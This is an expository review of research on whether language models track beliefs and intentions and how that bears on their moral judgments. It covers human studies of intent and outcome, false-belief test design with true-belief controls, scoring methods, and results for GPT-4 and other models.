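# Theory of mind in language models and its role in their moral judgment

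## What tracking another mind means, and where moral judgment needs it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain or predict behavior. Moral judgment draws on it, because people blame someone less for an accidental harm than for a deliberate one with the same result. Whether language models have this ability and whether their moral judgments depend on it are separate questions. Researchers have tried to answer both with short stories, many of which psychologists first wrote for children or adult volunteers.

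In one such story, used throughout, Grace and a friend are visiting a chemical plant. Grace gets coffee and puts a white powder in her friend's cup. The powder is poison, and the friend dies. The death is an accident if Grace thought the powder was sugar and murder if she knew it was poison, even though her action and its result are the same in both cases. In *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind*, Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007) asked whether an act is criminal because it causes harm or because the agent believes it will.

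To separate the two, researchers vary Grace's belief and the outcome independently. That gives four versions, here in the form that *Preserved intention understanding during moral judgments in schizophrenia* gives them:

| Version | What Grace believes | What the powder is | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral act | sugar | sugar | the friend is fine |
| Accidental harm | sugar | poison | the friend dies |
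| Attempted harm | poison | sugar | the friend is fine |
| Intended harm | poison | poison | the friend dies |

Accidental harm and attempted harm are the informative cases because the person's belief conflicts with the outcome. Someone who judged only by outcomes would condemn a person who caused harm by accident and excuse one who tried to poison someone and failed. Tsoi and Young (2018) report in *Moral reasoning* that adults instead rate the attempt as less permissible than the accident.

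### Belief, intention, motive, foreknowledge

The usual definition of theory of mind comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee has one. They called it a theory because nobody can directly observe mental states, and because a system of inferences about those states can predict what others will do. They thought purpose or intention was the state people attribute most widely, followed closely by belief, knowledge, doubt and pretense.

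Attributions can also nest. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, define the "order" of a question as the number of mental states one has to attribute to answer it. "What does Grace think the powder is?" is a first-order question, and "What does her friend think Grace believes about the powder?" is second-order. Moral judgment can depend on second-order beliefs. If a colleague hides the jar afterwards, whether he is protecting an innocent woman or shielding a murderer depends on what he thinks she knew. Premack and Woodruff estimate that humans can comfortably handle up to about four levels.

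Three further terms are easy to confuse. An *intention* is what an agent is trying to bring about by acting; in the accident, Grace intends to sweeten the coffee. A *motive* is her reason for wanting that result, and it can change a moral judgment. In an example from *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021), it is wrong for a father to hurt his daughter, but not if he is plucking sea urchin spines out of her foot to prevent an infection. *Foreknowledge* is the belief that some outcome will follow, whether or not the agent wants it. Suppose Grace knows that the only sweetener in the building gives her friend a stomach ache, and she uses it anyway because they are in a hurry. She foresees the stomach ache but does not intend it. *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction* describes how people ordinarily judge a harm that someone intends as the means to a goal to be worse than an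 equal harm that she foresees as a side effect. A test with only the question "did she do it on purpose?" may therefore miss much of what a moral judge needs to know.

### Why the belief has to be false

Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, an adult chimpanzee, short videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas. The fruit hung overhead in one and lay outside the cage in another. Sarah then chose between two photographs, only one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on the problem in which the actor had to unload cement blocks from a box before he could move it. Premack and Woodruff thought she was attributing to the actor a purpose and knowledge of how to achieve it. They admitted that the experiment could not rule out other explanations, such as Sarah completing a sequence familiar from her own life or picking what she would have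 done herself.

Commentators, among them the philosopher Daniel Dennett, saw a more general difficulty, which Bloom and German (2000) explain in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. In their example, a hungry animal is looking for chocolate that is in a basket. An observer who knows where the chocolate is can predict that the animal will try the basket without attributing any belief to it. Because a true belief leads to the same prediction as the facts, a correct prediction can show which of them the observer used only when the belief is false.

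Researchers therefore use the *false-belief test*, a story in which a character believes something untrue, followed by a question about what the character thinks or will do. Wimmer and Perner published the first version for children in 1983, and two formats have become classics.

In the moved-object story, Sally leaves a chocolate in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. When asked where Sally will look when she comes back, most four-year-olds correctly choose the basket, while younger children tend to point to the box.

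The other format uses a container with a misleading label. A character finds an opaque bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the question is what she thinks the bag contains. In an older version, an experimenter shows a child a tube that normally holds sweets, asks what is in it, takes out a pencil, and then asks what the child had thought was inside. Younger children typically don't report their original, mistaken belief.

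A model can pass a false-belief story without considering what Sally believes, by following a rule such as "name the place where the object was first". A *true-belief control*, a matched story in which the character knows the facts, can detect this. If Sally watches through the window while Anne moves the chocolate to the box, the correct answer becomes the box, and the rule gives the wrong answer.

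Bloom and German doubted that even a well-built false-belief test should be the standard measure of theory of mind. A child needs a lot besides theory of mind to pass it. She has to follow two characters, remember both locations, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. Three-year-olds also fail a matched task in which someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the photograph shows. That task doesn't involve belief, so their failure on the false-belief test may have little to do with understanding minds. The test leaves out much of theory of mind, too. Two-year-olds who want a toy from a high shelf name it and point to it more often if their parent was out of the room when it was put there, which suggests that they are adjusting to what the parent knows.

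Bloom and German concluded that failing the test proves little about a child, while passing it is informative. We cannot safely assume that passing is as informative about a language model. Unlike a two-year-old, a model has very probably been trained on many retellings of the Sally story that include the answer.

### What a language model does

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The program writes a reply by adding one token at a time and computing the probabilities again after each. Developers train it to predict the next token in enormous quantities of text, and Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, stress how surprising it was that a model with such a simple objective could handle a vast range of tasks. Developers don't write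 in a rule about false beliefs, so a model's way of handling Grace's belief comes from training.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on specially formatted examples so that it follows users' requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters label the model's outputs by how well they fit the behavior developers want, and training then makes the preferred kind of output more likely. If raters mark down a callous answer to a moral question about Grace, the model will give fewer such answers, but it may not understand any better what Grace believed.

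A *reasoning model* has been further trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Keller and Eisenmann note that such steps improve performance on various tasks in logic and relational reasoning. When asked about the coffee, a reasoning model may well write that Grace thought the powder was sugar before it gives its rating. Researchers need an experiment to find out whether the rating depended on that sentence.

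### Four steps from the story to the verdict

To judge Grace, a reader has to identify her mental state, use it, weigh it against the outcome, and report a judgment. Models can go wrong at any of these steps, and the mistakes need different tests.

**Identifying** the state means working out from the story that Grace thinks the powder is sugar. Many moral stories state the belief outright, which makes this step trivial. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, a review of research on people, warn that real wrongdoing is often subtle and ambiguous, especially in the cues to what the wrongdoer had in mind. A model that does well when the story states the belief has not shown that it can infer the belief itself.

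**Using** the state means letting it affect a prediction or a verdict, which takes more than knowing it. Tsoi and Young describe a story in which someone puts a cupcake in a bag and leaves, and a friend throws the bag away, thinking it is trash. Around the age when children begin to pass false-belief tests, they still tend to blame the friend, and they become more lenient about such accidents only later. One explanation is that they cannot yet use the friend's belief in their moral judgment. Kupfer and colleagues mention another, that the children may fully understand that it was an accident but think the friend should have looked in the bag. On that reading, they do use her mental state but blame her for being careless.

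**Weighing** means deciding how much an innocent belief counts when a friend has died. *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal* offers a model of how people judge accidents. The harm prompts a negative evaluation (he caused this, so he is bad), the intention prompts a neutral one (he did not mean it, so he is not bad), and the two conflict. To excuse the agent, a person has to hold back the negative response while keeping the innocent intention in mind. This takes effort, and Kupfer and colleagues report that participants under cognitive load judge an accident more harshly even though they still recognize it as an accident. So a severe judgment of Grace can come with a correct understanding of what she believed.

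**Reporting** turns the judgment into an answer to a particular question. Malle found that studies of "moral judgment" had variously asked how bad a behavior is, whether it is permissible, whether it is wrong, and how much blame the agent deserves. He treats these as different judgments that draw on different information. Grace's accident was certainly bad, but most people would not call it wrong, since wrongness usually implies an intentional violation. Some would still blame her a little for not checking the jar. A model that answers a question about permissibility as though it were about badness will seem to ignore intention, even though it may have followed the story well. Post-training could also interfere only at this stage, for instance by teaching a model to avoid the ends of a rating scale.

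A harsh rating of the accident does not show which of these went wrong, and a model could give a lenient rating without any of them taking place. For example, if the story says that Grace "accidentally" poisoned her friend, the adverb alone could lower the model's rating. That would be a *shortcut*, a surface regularity that gives the right answer on a test without tracking the character's mental state.

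This is why a model's agreement with people is weaker evidence of moral competence than it looks. A model matches human verdicts if its ratings are close to theirs, however it reaches them. *Moral competence* requires the model to reach its judgments by responding to the considerations that bear on them, so that its verdict on Grace changes when her belief changes but not when only the wording does. A competent model might also have to disagree with people, because human verdicts have faults of their own. In one American study that Kupfer and colleagues cite, strong partisans gave a wrongdoer from the other political side less credit for having acted by accident or for a good reason. A model that faithfully reproduced human ratings would reproduce that fault too.

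## How people use beliefs and intentions when they assign blame

To compare a model's moral judgments with people's, researchers need to know how much people care about intention. They can measure this with the four versions of Grace's story. The *intent effect* is how much a moral rating changes when only the intention changes, and the *outcome effect* is how much it changes when only the outcome changes.

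Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012), in *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents*, gave prisoners in Wisconsin 48 stories of this kind, including Grace's. Every story had all four versions, but each prisoner read only one of them. In Grace's story the label on the container, "sugar" or "toxic", accounted for her belief. The prisoners rated each action from 1 (morally forbidden) to 7 (morally permissible). These are the average ratings from the 25 who did not have psychopathy:

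| | No harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent intention | 6.02 (neutral act) | 3.84 (accidental harm) |
| Harmful intention | 2.41 (attempted harm) | 1.40 (intended harm) |

The intent effect is the average drop from the top row to the bottom row, ½[(6.02 − 2.41) + (3.84 − 1.40)], or about 3.0 points. The outcome effect is the average drop from left to right, about 1.6 points. The outcome matters more when the intention is innocent, since a harm lowers the rating by 2.2 points in the top row and by 1.0 in the bottom row. Part of that difference may come from the scale, because ratings of attempted harm are already near the bottom and cannot fall much further. *Neuroanatomical correlates of forgiving unintentional harms* reports the same pattern in other participants. Its effect sizes, in partial eta squared, are 0.82 for intent, 0.72 for outcome and 0.39 for their interaction. Partial eta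 squared is the share of variance that a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain.

Grace has the same innocent intention in the neutral version and in the accident, so only luck accounts for the difference between a rating of 6 and one near 4. Philosophers call this moral luck. Young (2011) points out that most people also feel that morality should not depend on luck. A model whose ratings did not depend on outcomes would be consistent with that principle but would not match human ratings.

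### Wrongness and punishment

The size of the outcome effect depends on what people are judging. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) describes two men who drive home drunk on the same snowy day. In Massachusetts, the man who hits a tree can expect a $250 fine, while the man who hits a girl faces at least two and a half years in prison. The two seem to have acted equally wrongly, but few people would want to punish them equally.

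To test this, Cushman split intention into belief and desire and varied both along with the outcome. In one of his stories, Jenny is welding metal in a sculpture class. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or does not, and she either thinks the heat will reach it or does not. Her partner then either suffers a burn or happens to let go in time. Eight settings with eight versions each made 64 stories. Cushman put them online and asked separate groups of 160 people about wrongness, permissibility, blame and punishment. The table gives the share of the variation in average ratings that each factor explained:

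| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| How permissible? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Belief affected people's judgments more than desire did on every question. Cushman finds this intuitive, since it is wrong to serve a guest a cake you believe is poisonous, even if you wish the guest no harm, but merely hoping an ordinary cake is poisonous does not make serving it wrong.

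The share of variation in permissibility ratings that the outcome explains can be higher than 3%. It is about a fifth among the Wisconsin prisoners' four average ratings. The stories may partly explain the difference, since Grace's friend dies and Jenny's partner only burns a hand. To show that a model weights outcomes too heavily, researchers need human ratings of the same stories on the same question. They also need to compare judgments within one moral domain, because Young and Saxe (2011) found that the role of intent differs between domains.

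Cushman's participants blamed people even for failed attempts, although earlier theorists had assumed that people consider someone's intention only after establishing that she caused a harm. He proposed that two processes compete. In the first, people start with a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the second, they start with an action and consider the mental states behind it. People use both processes to judge blame and punishment, but rely almost entirely on the second to judge wrongness.

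A further experiment produced an odd result that fits this account. In the story, Jenny tries to burn her partner, who lets go in time but is then burned by picking up a different piece of hot metal. People blamed Jenny markedly less than when nobody got hurt, although her beliefs, desires and actions were the same. Their ratings of wrongness fell only slightly. Cushman proposes that the burn prompts people to look for its cause, which leads them away from Jenny. If people only considered whether she had caused harm on purpose, the unrelated burn should have made no difference.

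### Children judge naughtiness by intention first

The psychologist Jean Piaget found in the 1930s that young children thought it worse to make a large ink stain by accident than a very small one on purpose. Older children thought the reverse. In *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) looked at when this change happens for different kinds of judgment. At a museum in Boston, they told two short stories to each of 293 children aged 4 to 8. In one, a boy throws a ball toward the box where it belongs and accidentally breaks his mother's mirror. In another, a boy tries to break the mirror, but the ball lands in the box. They asked the children whether the boy was naughty and whether he should be punished.

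On the first question of the first story, 53% of the children said that someone who caused an accident should be punished, while 34% called him naughty. For the failed attempt, 56% said he should be punished and 77% called him naughty. Children, like adults, gave the outcome more weight when they decided on punishment than when they judged naughtiness. The four-year-olds did not make this distinction, which appeared at age five and grew with each year.

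Older children were less willing to punish accidents, and their answers about naughtiness statistically accounted for most of this trend. Willingness to punish accounted for much less of the age trend in judgments of naughtiness. When children first said whether the boy was naughty, 30% wanted to punish him for the accident, compared with 52% when the punishment question came first. Answering the punishment question first barely changed their judgments of naughtiness. Cushman and colleagues conclude that children first acquire a concept of wrongness that depends on intention, and that this concept then restrains their wish to punish. The evidence for that sequence is indirect, because the researchers tested each child only once.

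The analysis included only stories where the child had correctly said what the character wanted and what he had done. The children who condemned the accident therefore knew that the boy had not meant to break the mirror. Better theory of mind alone also cannot easily explain why judgments of naughtiness changed before judgments of punishment, since both require the same understanding of what the boy wanted.

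### The right temporoparietal junction

Young and Saxe (2008) distinguish "encoding", which means identifying a belief, from "integration", which means using it to reach a verdict. Much of the brain research on these steps concerns the right temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the right ear that is active when people think about what others believe.

Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007) scanned people's brains as they judged the four kinds of story, using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The region was active above its baseline for all four kinds, and most active for attempted harm, where the agent's belief is the only reason to condemn her. *Neural evidence for "intuitive prosecution"* (2011) reports that activity was also high when people withheld praise from someone who had helped by accident.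 In *Innocent intentions* (Young and Saxe, 2009), people with more activity in this region assigned less blame for accidental harm.

People also seem to think about others' beliefs when nobody mentions them. In a separate imaging study, Young and Saxe (2009) had participants read stories that did not state what the character believed. Activity in the region was higher when participants read a morally relevant fact, such as that a powder is poison, than when they read other facts. They take this as evidence that people infer the belief spontaneously. Their interpretation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the scanner measures where brain activity rises, not what the person is thinking.

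Imaging also cannot show that a moral judgment depends on activity in the right temporoparietal junction. To test that, Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010), in *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, briefly disturbed the region with a magnetic coil held near the head, before the judgment in one experiment and during it in another. In both, participants relied less on the agent's mental state than when a control site was stimulated. The effect was most striking for attempted harm, which participants rated as less forbidden. Saxe told MIT News that stimulation biases people's moral judgments without completely reversing them.

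Later work has left the region's role unsettled. In *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, researchers applied a weak electric current to both sides of the head. According to the review *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, exciting the left junction while inhibiting the right reduced blame for failed attempts, and the reverse increased blame for harms that succeeded. Because the current affected both sides at once, these results cannot isolate the effect of the right junction. Obeso, Moisa and colleagues (2018), in *A causal role for right temporo-parietal junction in signaling moral conflict*, studied decisions about donating money and proposed that the region signals conflict between moral and material values. If it signals conflict more generally, magnetic stimulation might change how people judge attempted harm, where the actor's belief doesn't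 match the outcome, without impairing their understanding of that belief.

### Groups that judge differently

If moral judgment required only tracking beliefs, people who track them equally well should judge Grace similarly. Moran, Young and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism* with 13 autistic adults whose average IQ was 120. On 12 false-belief stories, their accuracy and speed did not differ reliably from those of 13 non-autistic adults. Both groups then rated how permissible actions were in the crossed design. The text stayed on the screen, so they did not have to remember what the character believed.

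The autistic adults rated accidental harms as less permissible than a second group of 15 non-autistic adults did. The groups did not differ reliably on the other three kinds of story. On the seven-point scale, the autistic group's ratings averaged 4.6 across neutral acts and accidents combined, compared with 5.5 for the other group. The non-autistic adults judged attempts to be clearly worse than accidents, while the autistic adults did not reliably distinguish the two.

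Moran and colleagues conclude that the autistic adults gave less weight to the innocent intention. This is tentative because the group had only 13 people, and the groups may also have differed in what they considered careless. The researchers ask whether it is reasonable to assume that white powder in an unfamiliar chemical plant is sugar. They also stress that these judgments have no correct answer, so rating someone more harshly than other adults do is not a mistake.

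Psychopathic offenders differed in the opposite direction, judging accidents more leniently. The 20 in the Wisconsin study gave accidents an average rating of 4.63, compared with 3.84 from the 25 other prisoners. The two groups hardly differed on the other three versions of the stories. The difference on accidents was borderline significant across participants, although it appeared in 37 of the 48 stories. Young and colleagues suggest that psychopathic offenders react less to the victim's suffering, so the harm counts less against the innocent intention.

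The psychopathic group's four averages give an intent effect of about 3.5 points, larger than the comparison group's 3.0. A large intent effect can therefore reflect less concern about the harm rather than better moral judgment, and this could also be true of a model that excuses every accident.

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead involved in emotion, affects judgments of attempted harm instead. Moran and colleagues describe earlier research in which patients with this damage read the same scenarios and judged failed attempts permissible. They appeared to understand the harmful intention but not to react to it emotionally.

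Older adults tend to condemn accidents more than younger adults do, and psychologists have described this as giving more weight to outcomes. *Age-Related Differences in Moral Judgment* (Margoni, Geipel and colleagues, 2023) complicates that description. In one of its stories, Chloe works at a dog pound and sells a dog that turns out to have rabies. She had not inspected it, but her colleagues had told her the dogs were healthy. The first of the paper's two studies compared 40 adults aged 75 or over with 40 aged 19 to 39, and the older group judged accidents like this more wrong and more deserving of punishment.

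The older adults also thought from the start that such accidents were more likely. Before learning the outcome, they put the probability at 53% on average, and the younger adults put it at 37%. After learning it, the estimates rose to 79% and 51%. The proportional increase did not differ reliably between the groups, so hindsight does not seem to explain the older adults' harsher verdicts. Margoni and colleagues propose that people who expect an accident see more negligence in someone who fails to prevent it. The older adults' apparent greater attention to the outcome may therefore partly reflect a different view of what Chloe should have known.

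The outcome, or the moral judgment itself, can also affect which mental state people attribute. Kupfer and colleagues call inferring a mental state from an outcome "backwards inference". Margoni and colleagues found that older adults were more likely to say that people like Chloe had intended to cause the accident, and suggest that these adults may have seen her failure to inspect the dog as deliberate. Moral judgments can also affect attributions of intention, as when people more readily call a foreseen side effect intentional if it is bad. So if someone sees more malice in Chloe and judges her more harshly, that alone doesn't show that the perceived malice caused the harsher judgment.

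People can pass a belief test and still not weigh intentions in the typical way when they make moral judgments. The autistic adults passed one but judged accidents differently, and many children condemned an accident after correctly saying what the boy had wanted. The magnetic stimulation experiments support the idea that moral judgment uses theory of mind, but they only partly shifted ratings, so they cannot establish how someone with no ability to represent beliefs would judge Grace.

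## Giving a model a false-belief test

Before a language model can take Grace's belief into account, it has to work out what she believed. A false-belief test can check whether it can do so, but the score depends heavily on how the tester writes the stories and collects and marks the replies.

### Writing the stories

The Sally story and its answer may be in a model's training data, so the tester needs new stories. In August 2021, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories for *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023). The models Kosinski tested were trained on text from before September 2021.

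New names and objects may not be enough, because a model could still recognize the plot. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) therefore used three versions of each classic test: the original, one with only details such as names and objects changed, and a completely new story about the same kind of mental state. A model that does well on the original and badly on the new story was probably relying on familiar text. But the new story could also be harder, so it helps to give both to people. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) did this with stories about hints, and both people and one of the models did better on the new ones.

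Once a test story is published, later models may be trained on it. Kosinski put his stories online, where the developers of later models could have collected them. The stories used in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) are available only on request, to keep them out of training data. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* that outsiders have almost no way of checking what a model has seen if the company keeps its training text secret.

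The wording can also give away the answer. Kosinski used the words "popcorn" and "chocolate" equally often in each story, so that a model could not succeed by naming the more frequent one. Trott and colleagues varied which hiding place came first in the story and which came last. They also found that both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief when the final sentence began "John thinks the book is in the" than when it described where John looks for it. A tester who used "thinks" in the false-belief stories and "looks" in the controls would therefore be measuring the effects of both the verb and the character's belief.

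### Eight versions of one story

One of Kosinski's stories is about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag and reads the label but does not look inside. The model then completes two sentences, each in a fresh session. In one, Sam opens the bag and looks inside, and the model should answer "popcorn" if it has followed the story. In the other, she calls a friend to say what she has found, and the model should answer "chocolate".

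Kosinski added three true-belief controls, each of which removes one reason for Sam's mistake. The table shows the correct completion of Sam's phone call in each version, along with the answers from two rules that ignore what Sam believes.

| Version | What happens | Correct answer | Rule: name what the label says | Rule: name what is in the bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Sam reads the label and does not look inside | chocolate | chocolate (right) | popcorn (wrong) |
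| Open container | Sam looks inside before reading the label | popcorn | chocolate (wrong) | popcorn (right) |
| Correct label | The label says "popcorn" | popcorn | popcorn (right) | popcorn (right) |
| Informed protagonist | Sam's cousin tells her what is inside, and she believes it | popcorn | chocolate (wrong) | popcorn (right) |

Swapping "popcorn" and "chocolate" throughout gives four more versions. These detect a model that favors one word, perhaps because people are more likely to call a friend about chocolate than about popcorn.

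Kosinski's controls for the moved-object story follow the same logic. In one, the character is still in the room when the object is moved. In another, someone tells him about the move afterwards. In the third, the other character takes the object out and puts it back in the same place.

A model solves one of Kosinski's tasks only if it gets all eight versions right. Each version requires two correct completions, one about what the character believes and one about what the bag actually contains. If each completion were a choice between two answers, blind guessing would get all 16 right with a probability of 1 in 65,536.

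The two rules in the table show why it matters to score whole tasks. Naming the label gives the right answer in four of the eight versions, including the false-belief story. Naming the contents gives the right answer in six, so a model that never took Sam into account would score 75% if the tester counted correct answers. Under Kosinski's scoring rule, neither strategy solves any tasks.

However, the rule treats a near miss as a complete failure. Suppose a model gets each of the 16 answers right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. It would solve only 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, of the tasks. Real errors probably cluster in particular stories and controls, but a model can still score low even if it usually gets beliefs right. Accuracy on each version is therefore worth reporting alongside the strict score. Some benchmarks use a milder rule, "story accuracy", which Chen and colleagues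 describe as giving credit for a story only if the model answers every question about it correctly.

### Collecting and marking the answers

The simplest way to get an answer from a model is to let it write one. Kosinski did this with unfinished sentences, so that the first word would usually give the answer. He set the *temperature*, which controls how much a model's replies vary, to its minimum. He also raised it and collected 1,000 completions of each sentence to see how stable the answers were. When Sam had looked inside the bag, 88.5% of GPT-4's completions had her tell her friend about popcorn and 11.5% about chocolate. The single low-temperature answer was correct, so on its own it would have hidden these errors.

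Researchers can also use repeated completions to find where in a story a model's answer changes. Kosinski gave GPT-4 the story one sentence at a time. After "Here is a bag filled with popcorn", GPT-4 almost always had Sam tell her friend about popcorn. Chocolate became a more likely answer once the story mentioned the false label, and nearly certain once it said that Sam did not look inside. Throughout, GPT-4 gave popcorn as the bag's actual contents.

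Another method is to read the model's probabilities directly. Street and colleagues asked whether statements about a story were true or false and added up the probabilities of the different ways of writing each answer:

P(true) = Σ exp(xᵢ) / [Σ exp(xᵢ) + Σ exp(yⱼ)]

Here xᵢ are the model's scores for "True", "true" and "TRUE", and yⱼ are its scores for the three spellings of "false". If the spellings of "true" have a total probability of 0.4 and those of "false" have 0.1, then P(true) is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. Anything above 50% counts as "true". This method avoids interpreting free text, but it works only if the developer makes the probabilities available. Street and colleagues had to leave out Google's Gemini because its interface did not provide them.

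Trott and colleagues instead used the *log odds*, the log probability of the object's starting location minus the log probability of its final location. The value should be positive if the character missed the move and negative if he saw it. Suppose a model's log odds are 2.0 when he missed the move and 0.5 when he saw it. The model is sensitive to what the character knows, because the value is lower when he saw the move, but its second answer is wrong because the value is still positive. A tester should therefore report sensitivity and accuracy separately.

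Open questions show more of what the model has understood, but marking them is more subjective. Van Duijn and colleagues followed "Where will Sally look for the ball?" with "Why?", and two expert raters agreed on a score from 0 to 2 for the explanation. GPT-3 did much worse on these open questions than on Kosinski's unfinished sentences, and Van Duijn and colleagues think the difference in format probably explains the gap.

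With true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, the tester also has to balance the correct answers. Google's LaMDA answered "true" to every one of Street and colleagues' statements. It scored 50% because half of them were true, but it would have scored 80% if 80% of them had been true.

Testers should settle all these choices before they see any answers, including what to do with replies that fit no category. If they decide afterwards, they could pick the rule that raises or lowers a model's score. In one of Kosinski's stories, a detective finds a container that could hold bullets or pills, and a model might write that he expects "valuable evidence". Kosinski counted such replies as wrong, although he admits that some were not clearly mistaken.

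### Kosinski's results

Kosinski gave his 40 tasks to 11 models released between 2018 and 2023. The smaller and older ones solved none. GPT-3-davinci-003, from November 2022, and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, from March 2023, each solved 20%, which is below the average for three-year-olds. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 66% to 84%. It solved 90% of the container stories and 60% of the moved-object stories.

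In an earlier version of the study, GPT-3-davinci-003 scored 90%. After reviewers pointed out flaws in the stories, Kosinski revised them and the model's score fell to 60%. It fell to 20% when he added the true-belief controls. The same two changes lowered GPT-4's score only from 95% to 75%. We can therefore learn very little from a high score on false-belief stories alone, since the gap between the two models grew from five points on the original test to 55 on the final one.

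Kosinski compares GPT-4's score of 75% to the performance of six-year-olds. The children's figures come from a meta-analysis of 178 studies. Most of these would have marked answers less strictly than he did, so the comparison is rough and may understate GPT-4's performance.

He suggests that something like theory of mind may have emerged in models as a by-product of learning language. In his view, a model that had only memorized similar stories would still need this ability to adapt the answers to the controls and reversed versions. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, reply that researchers should also test other explanations, such as associative learning. The simple rules in the table can't explain GPT-4's result on most of the tasks, but more complicated rules might.

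### Comparisons with children

Van Duijn and colleagues compared 11 models with 73 children from Dutch and international schools. The 37 children aged 7 and 8 took the Sally test and a harder one about an ice-cream van. In it, the driver tells Sally that he is moving from the fountain to the swings. He later tells Anne too, but Sally does not know this. The question is where Sally thinks Anne has gone to buy ice cream, and the answer is the fountain. Sally holds a second-order false belief, because she is wrong about what Anne believes.

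Most of the larger models did better than the children on the Sally test. On the ice-cream test, only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did, and their scores were lower than on the Sally test. Keller and Eisenmann note that large models that passed the original ice-cream story sometimes failed the rewritten ones, so some of the success may have depended on familiar wording. The children also had to type their explanations, which may have lowered seven-year-olds' scores for reasons unrelated to theory of mind.

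Across their tests, van Duijn and colleagues found that models with instruction tuning did much better than most of those without it. They suggest that this training rewards cooperative communication, which requires attention to what the other person knows. The training may also make models better at answering questions. The researchers tried to allow for this by giving the untuned models sentences to complete, and by supplying the correct answer before asking them to explain it.

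### GPT-4 would not say what Lisa knew

Strachan and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the open-weight model LLaMA2-70B on false beliefs, irony, hints, complicated social stories and faux pas. Each model took each test 15 times in separate sessions, and 250 people took the tests for comparison. All three models and nearly all the people answered the false-belief stories correctly, whether the stories were published or newly written, so these stories were too easy to distinguish the models from each other or from people. Memory of the published wording cannot easily explain the near-perfect scores on the new stories, although some critics have attributed the study's strong results to memorized test items.

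GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and the social stories but clearly worse on faux pas. In one faux pas story, Jill has just bought curtains for her new house. Her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and only "no" counts as correct. GPT-4 recognized that Jill would be hurt, but typically replied that the story did not say whether Lisa knew. Only two of the 349 responses from the GPT models said that the speaker knew.

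Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, it might find several explanations equally likely, or it might recognize the most likely explanation but not commit to it. They then asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or did not know. GPT-4 answered every question correctly, which shows that it could make the inference and supports the third explanation. They call this failure to commit "hyperconservatism" and suggest that it comes from training meant to stop models making things up. That cause is a guess, since they could not inspect the training.

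LLaMA2-70B had the opposite result. It was the weakest model on most of the other tests, yet it beat people on faux pas, with a perfect score in 14 of its 15 sessions. This mostly reflected the test's lack of a true-belief control. The right answer is always "no", so a model that always assumes ignorance will score 100%. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories in three versions, which suggested that the speaker did not know, suggested that she did, or gave no clue. People and GPT-4 changed their answers accordingly. LLaMA2-70B did not distinguish between the last two versions, and in all three it said that someone had made an offensive remark.

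Both problems could affect a moral test. If a story implied, without saying so, that Grace thought the powder was sugar, a cautious model might reply that nobody can tell what she believed, and the tester might wrongly conclude that it cannot infer innocent beliefs. A model that always assumed ignorance would appear to understand accidents well, and its error would show only in a story about deliberate poisoning.

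### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

Street and colleagues tested how many nested mental states a model can follow. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with ten statements about mental states and ten about facts. They made the factual statements equally long so that they could tell a failure to follow mental states from a failure to follow complicated sentences. They count the reader's own thought as the first order, so "Grace thinks the powder is sugar" is second-order, one higher than in Chen and colleagues' count.

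For comparison, they collected 29,259 responses from UK adults, each to a single statement. The table shows the percentage of statements about mental states, from the third order up, that each group got right. Flan-PaLM is a Google model from the same period as GPT-4.

| Order | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.6 | 94.6 | 92.9 |
| 4 | 73.2 | 78.6 | 82.1 |
| 5 | 82.1 | 76.8 | 98.2 |
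| 6 | 92.9 | 71.4 | 82.1 |

Street and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between GPT-4 and adults at the sixth order, although they write in their summary that GPT-4 did better. Adults did significantly better at the fifth. GPT-4's lead at the sixth order was six answers out of 56, which came from only 14 statements, each presented in four ways. With so few statements, one or two confusing sentences could also explain why the fourth order looks harder than the sixth.

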